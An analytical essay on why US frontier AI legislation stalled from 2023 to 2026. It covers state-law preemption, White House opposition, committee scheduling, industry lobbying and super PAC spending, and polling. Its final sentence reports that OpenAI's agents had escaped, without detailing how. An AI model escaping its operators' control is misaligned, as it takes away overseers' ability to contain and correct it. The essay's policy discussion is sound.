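Nearly all bills in Congress fail. Members introduced about 16,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and 274 became law, fewer than 2 per cent. The success rate is a little higher if we count bills whose text leaders added to other bills, which happens often, but any frontier AI bill still starts with poor odds. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. At the usual rate, one or two of them would become law, and most of the 99 have nothing to do with frontier safety.

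At least one AI bill has passed, helped by a combination of advantages that no frontier bill has had. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Victims, some of them teenagers, could tell members of Congress what had happened to them. The First Lady campaigned for the bill, large technology companies supported it, and it left state laws largely alone. Its main Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, could not agree on a frontier bill a year later.

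### Preemption and the privacy precedent

A frontier AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it needs support from both parties. Most Republican negotiators insist that it override state laws, while most Democrats and safety groups insist that states remain free to pass stricter ones.

This fits events since 2025 well. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium that offered no federal rules in exchange. When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan did offer federal rules in June 2026, the AFL-CIO (the main trade union federation), the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed their preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Hashim and Irwin reported that Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who were preparing a rival bill, said they disliked the FRONTIER Act because of preemption. When Trahan dropped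 preemption in November, Obernolte did not join the new version, though he may also have had other reasons.

Congress has been stuck on preemption in privacy legislation for much longer. The Federal Trade Commission asked for an online privacy law in 2000, and Congress has never passed a comprehensive one. It came close in 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2. Nancy Pelosi of California, then Speaker, objected that the bill protected consumers less than her state's law did, and it never reached the floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. In 2024 she and the House committee's Republican chair agreed on a new draft, but House Republican leaders disliked it and the committee cancelled its markup at the last minute. Besides preemption, members disagreed about whether individuals should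 be able to sue.

By then nearly 20 states had their own privacy laws. Every new state law gives companies another reason to want preemption and states more to lose from it, so waiting probably made a deal harder. Frontier AI has three state laws, which use nearly the same wording, so a compromise should still be easier than it was for privacy. Congress has settled preemption both ways in other fields. Federal health privacy rules let states be stricter, while the federal law on junk email overrides most state laws on the subject.

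Preemption can't explain the earlier failures, though. Neither the 2024 bill to authorise the AI Safety Institute nor Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill has passed, even though neither contains a general ban on state laws.

### The White House

A president can stop a bill without vetoing it, because leaders of his own party rarely spend weeks of floor time on a bill he opposes. In September 2026 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of frontier models, "guardrails there make sense to me". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) contrasted his position with that of Trump, who saw no role for Congress. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

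Two weeks later, the Senate talks stalled. Trump's position may have limited what Cruz could offer, but Cruz gave Everett and Gold a simpler reason, saying, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill."

White House opposition could explain why no comprehensive law passed between January 2025 and the autumn of 2026, but not why none passed in 2023 and 2024, when President Joe Biden favoured regulation and Democrats held the Senate. A president's support isn't enough to pass a law either, since Congress didn't preempt state laws despite Trump's repeated requests.

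His administration then moved partway towards the safety groups' position. Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax in September, but by early October the White House had set up its Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force later gave frontier developers a deadline for hiring outside auditors. That would make it harder for Trump to argue that a law requiring audits was unreasonable. But the change may also have reduced the pressure for a law, because the administration can now point to audits it arranged without Congress.

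### Committees and party leaders

A bill can fail without any opposition if a committee chair spends the time on other business. The clearest case is Grassley's whistleblower bill, which spent more than a year in committee despite having sponsors in both parties.

Rivalry makes this worse for larger bills. In June 2026 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, rather than to Obernolte. Democratic leaders were annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them. Ted Lieu, who helped lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, told Roll Call that the commission would have its own framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, by the end of the year. Democrats who expected to be in the majority by January had good reason to wait for that framework.

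Control of the schedule explains what happened to narrow bills throughout the period, but it explains little about the Thune-Klobuchar talks, because the negotiators controlled the committee and the floor.

### Industry lobbying and election money

Lobbyists for AI companies can offer members draft text, technical advice and warnings about cost. Since most bills fail, opponents often need to persuade only a few people to delay a bill.

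The industry has many lobbyists, but Public Citizen's figures exaggerate the opposition to frontier bills. Public Citizen counted 3,570 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, according to Sludge (2026), and its report *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* put the growth over three years at nearly 170 per cent. Both figures include anyone who reported the subject even once, and they cover work on data centres and self-driving vehicles. Only 30 per cent of these lobbyists worked for software and services companies, while others worked for hospitals, banks, manufacturers and the media. Truthout, using a separate analysis by the research group OpenSecrets, reported that 774 organisations had lobbyists working on AI in 2025 and that the sharp rise began in 2023.

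Spending figures have a similar problem, because companies report a total for all their lobbying, including tax and antitrust.

| Who | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2025 | $26.3 million |
| Amazon | 2025 | $17.9 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 2025 | $13.1 million |
| Microsoft | 2025 | $9.4 million |
| Nvidia | 2025 | $4.9 million |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million |
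| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September 2026 | $7.5 million |

The 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The 2026 figures come from POGO and Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Meta's spending in that quarter was about twice the total that Americans for Responsible Innovation had disclosed since it began lobbying.

Election spending came later. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center calculated in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 election. Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that the AI super PACs had spent a total of $79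 million on House and Senate races.

Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, dominated election spending. The main figures come from Citation Needed's spending tracker, which has a page on each network. The figures for Public First run to late October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger safeguards |
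| Main funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic and its staff |
| Spending on federal races | $37.6 million across 50 races | $23.3 million across 14 races |
| Alex Bores, New York House primary | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |
| Next largest sum | $5.2 million for Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee, North Carolina House |

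Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Brad Carson heads both Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First's Democratic arm. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) noted that the company barred spending its money on elections.

In late June, Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and their opponents $22 million. The claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action made to POGO, is therefore wrong about the elections. Public First spent nearly $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who later co-sponsored the outline of the SAFE AI Act, though she may already have favoured regulation.

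Almost all of Leading the Future's spending against candidates went on Bores, who wrote New York's frontier law, in what looks like an attempt to make an example of him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Graham lost in November. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

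The money may have affected Congress despite the defeats. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. White argued in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that much of the crypto groups' influence came from lawmakers' fear of them. If a member decides not to sponsor a frontier bill because of a possible $8 million campaign against them, there is no public record of that decision.

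Industry money has probably done more to keep preemption in the negotiations than to stop Congress from legislating, since companies cannot get preemption without a federal law. Leading the Future began in August 2025, too late to have affected the failures of 2023 and 2024. Large technology companies also supported both the AI Safety Institute bill and the 2025 moratorium, but Congress passed neither.

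Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, disagreed. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," Newsweek quoted him as saying. But the companies that fund political campaigns want different laws from one another, and some are funding candidates who want more regulation.

### What safety groups would accept

Supporters of a cause can also block each other. If one safety group calls a bill the best available and another calls it dangerous, an undecided member can reasonably wait until they agree.

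In 2026, safety advocates disagreed over whether to accept narrow preemption of state laws, and ControlAI wanted a ban on superintelligence. A congressional office that asked advocates for their minimum terms could have received three different answers.

Still, disagreement among safety groups is one of the weaker explanations. The groups were fairly united behind the institute bill in 2024, and it did not pass. Most of the larger ones signed the same letter in September 2026. They also have few lobbyists, so agreement among them would not have removed Cruz's or Trump's objections. The split between Trahan and her party's leaders probably did more damage than any dispute between advocacy groups.

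### Why public support has not been enough

Most Americans have wanted AI regulation for years. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent were more concerned that it would go too far. Gallup asked people that year to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In the late 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent wanted safety guardrails, 74 per cent also said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek.

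None of these questions covers the issues Congress is stuck on: whether federal law should override state law, whether companies or officials should test models, and who should be able to block a release. A senator can support guardrails and still oppose every bill on offer. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety while blocking Mark Warner's bill.

People also have to care enough to change their vote. In Gallup's regular surveys of 2023 and 2024, hardly anyone named AI as the country's most important problem. Interest rose sharply in 2026, but much of it concerned data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and Campaign Legal Center cited a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed one in their area. Even in 2026, AI was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail, according to *What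 the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

Proposals with strong public support often fail in the Senate. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a proposal to extend the checks failed because it won 54 votes and needed 60.

Disasters sometimes get stalled bills passed. A bill to strengthen federal drug regulation had been stuck for more than four years when an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in the autumn of 1937. The bill became law the following June. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed lawmakers in 2026, but it was far less serious, and Congress had only a few working weeks left before the election.

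### How much of the stall is specific to AI?

Four of the measures that failed or stalled make a useful test, because each explanation should apply to the bills it claims to explain.

| Possible obstacle | Institute bill, 2024 | Grassley's bill, from 2025 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Thune-Klobuchar talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| White House opposition | Only from the incoming president | No clear sign | Possibly | Probably |
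| Committees, leaders or a few objectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less than usual |
| Industry opposition | Little | No clear sign | Some | Unclear |
| Disagreement among safety groups | Little | No | Some | Little |
| Low public attention | Yes | Yes, until 2026 | Less | No |

Ordinary congressional procedure hindered the widest range of bills. Preemption was the largest additional obstacle for broad bills in 2026, and the White House was probably the next largest. These obstacles are not unique to AI, since a privacy bill faced most of them in 2022, with some of the same people involved.

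AI does add two difficulties. Models change so quickly that a bill can become outdated within a two-year Congress, forcing sponsors to renegotiate it. People also disagree about the danger itself, whereas almost nobody doubted that companies were collecting personal data. But four years without a law is not unusual for a new technology. The failure of even small measures on testing and whistleblowers most needs explaining, and a few objectors and a lack of committee time are a more convincing explanation than any theory about the AI industry's power.

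### The case for waiting

Some people think Congress was right not to act, partly because early laws would have set the wrong thresholds, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill or a law that defined the frontier by GPT-4 would have done. Congress is slow to correct such mistakes. Its 1986 law on electronic communications still gives stored emails less protection once they are more than 180 days old, a rule from a time when few people kept email that long.

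The other argument is that regulation burdens smaller companies more. Suppose a law costs each developer $2 million a year in audits, lawyers and paperwork. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, but 0.02 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Large companies may therefore accept rules that hurt their smaller competitors more. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a newspaper column (Carney, 2026), complains that big business did not need to capture the AI rules because it had created them.

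The delay had some benefits. California, New York and Illinois tried out rules that Congress could copy, and the 2026 bills define incidents and evaluators far better than the one-page framework of 2023 did. A licensing law passed in 2023 would probably have been bad, since nobody could say what evidence should be required for a licence.

But Congress could have dealt with both objections in the text of a bill. It can let an agency adjust a threshold as models change and exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending, as the state laws do. The argument for waiting also depends on the government learning something in the meantime. The AI Safety Institute bill would have funded that learning, and Grassley's bill would have helped employees tell officials what was happening inside the companies. Neither bill depends on a computing threshold or requires a start-up to hire an auditor.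 Without a law designed for the purpose, the administration used export controls against Fable 5 in June 2026, and a month later no federal statute specifically required OpenAI to report that its agents had escaped.
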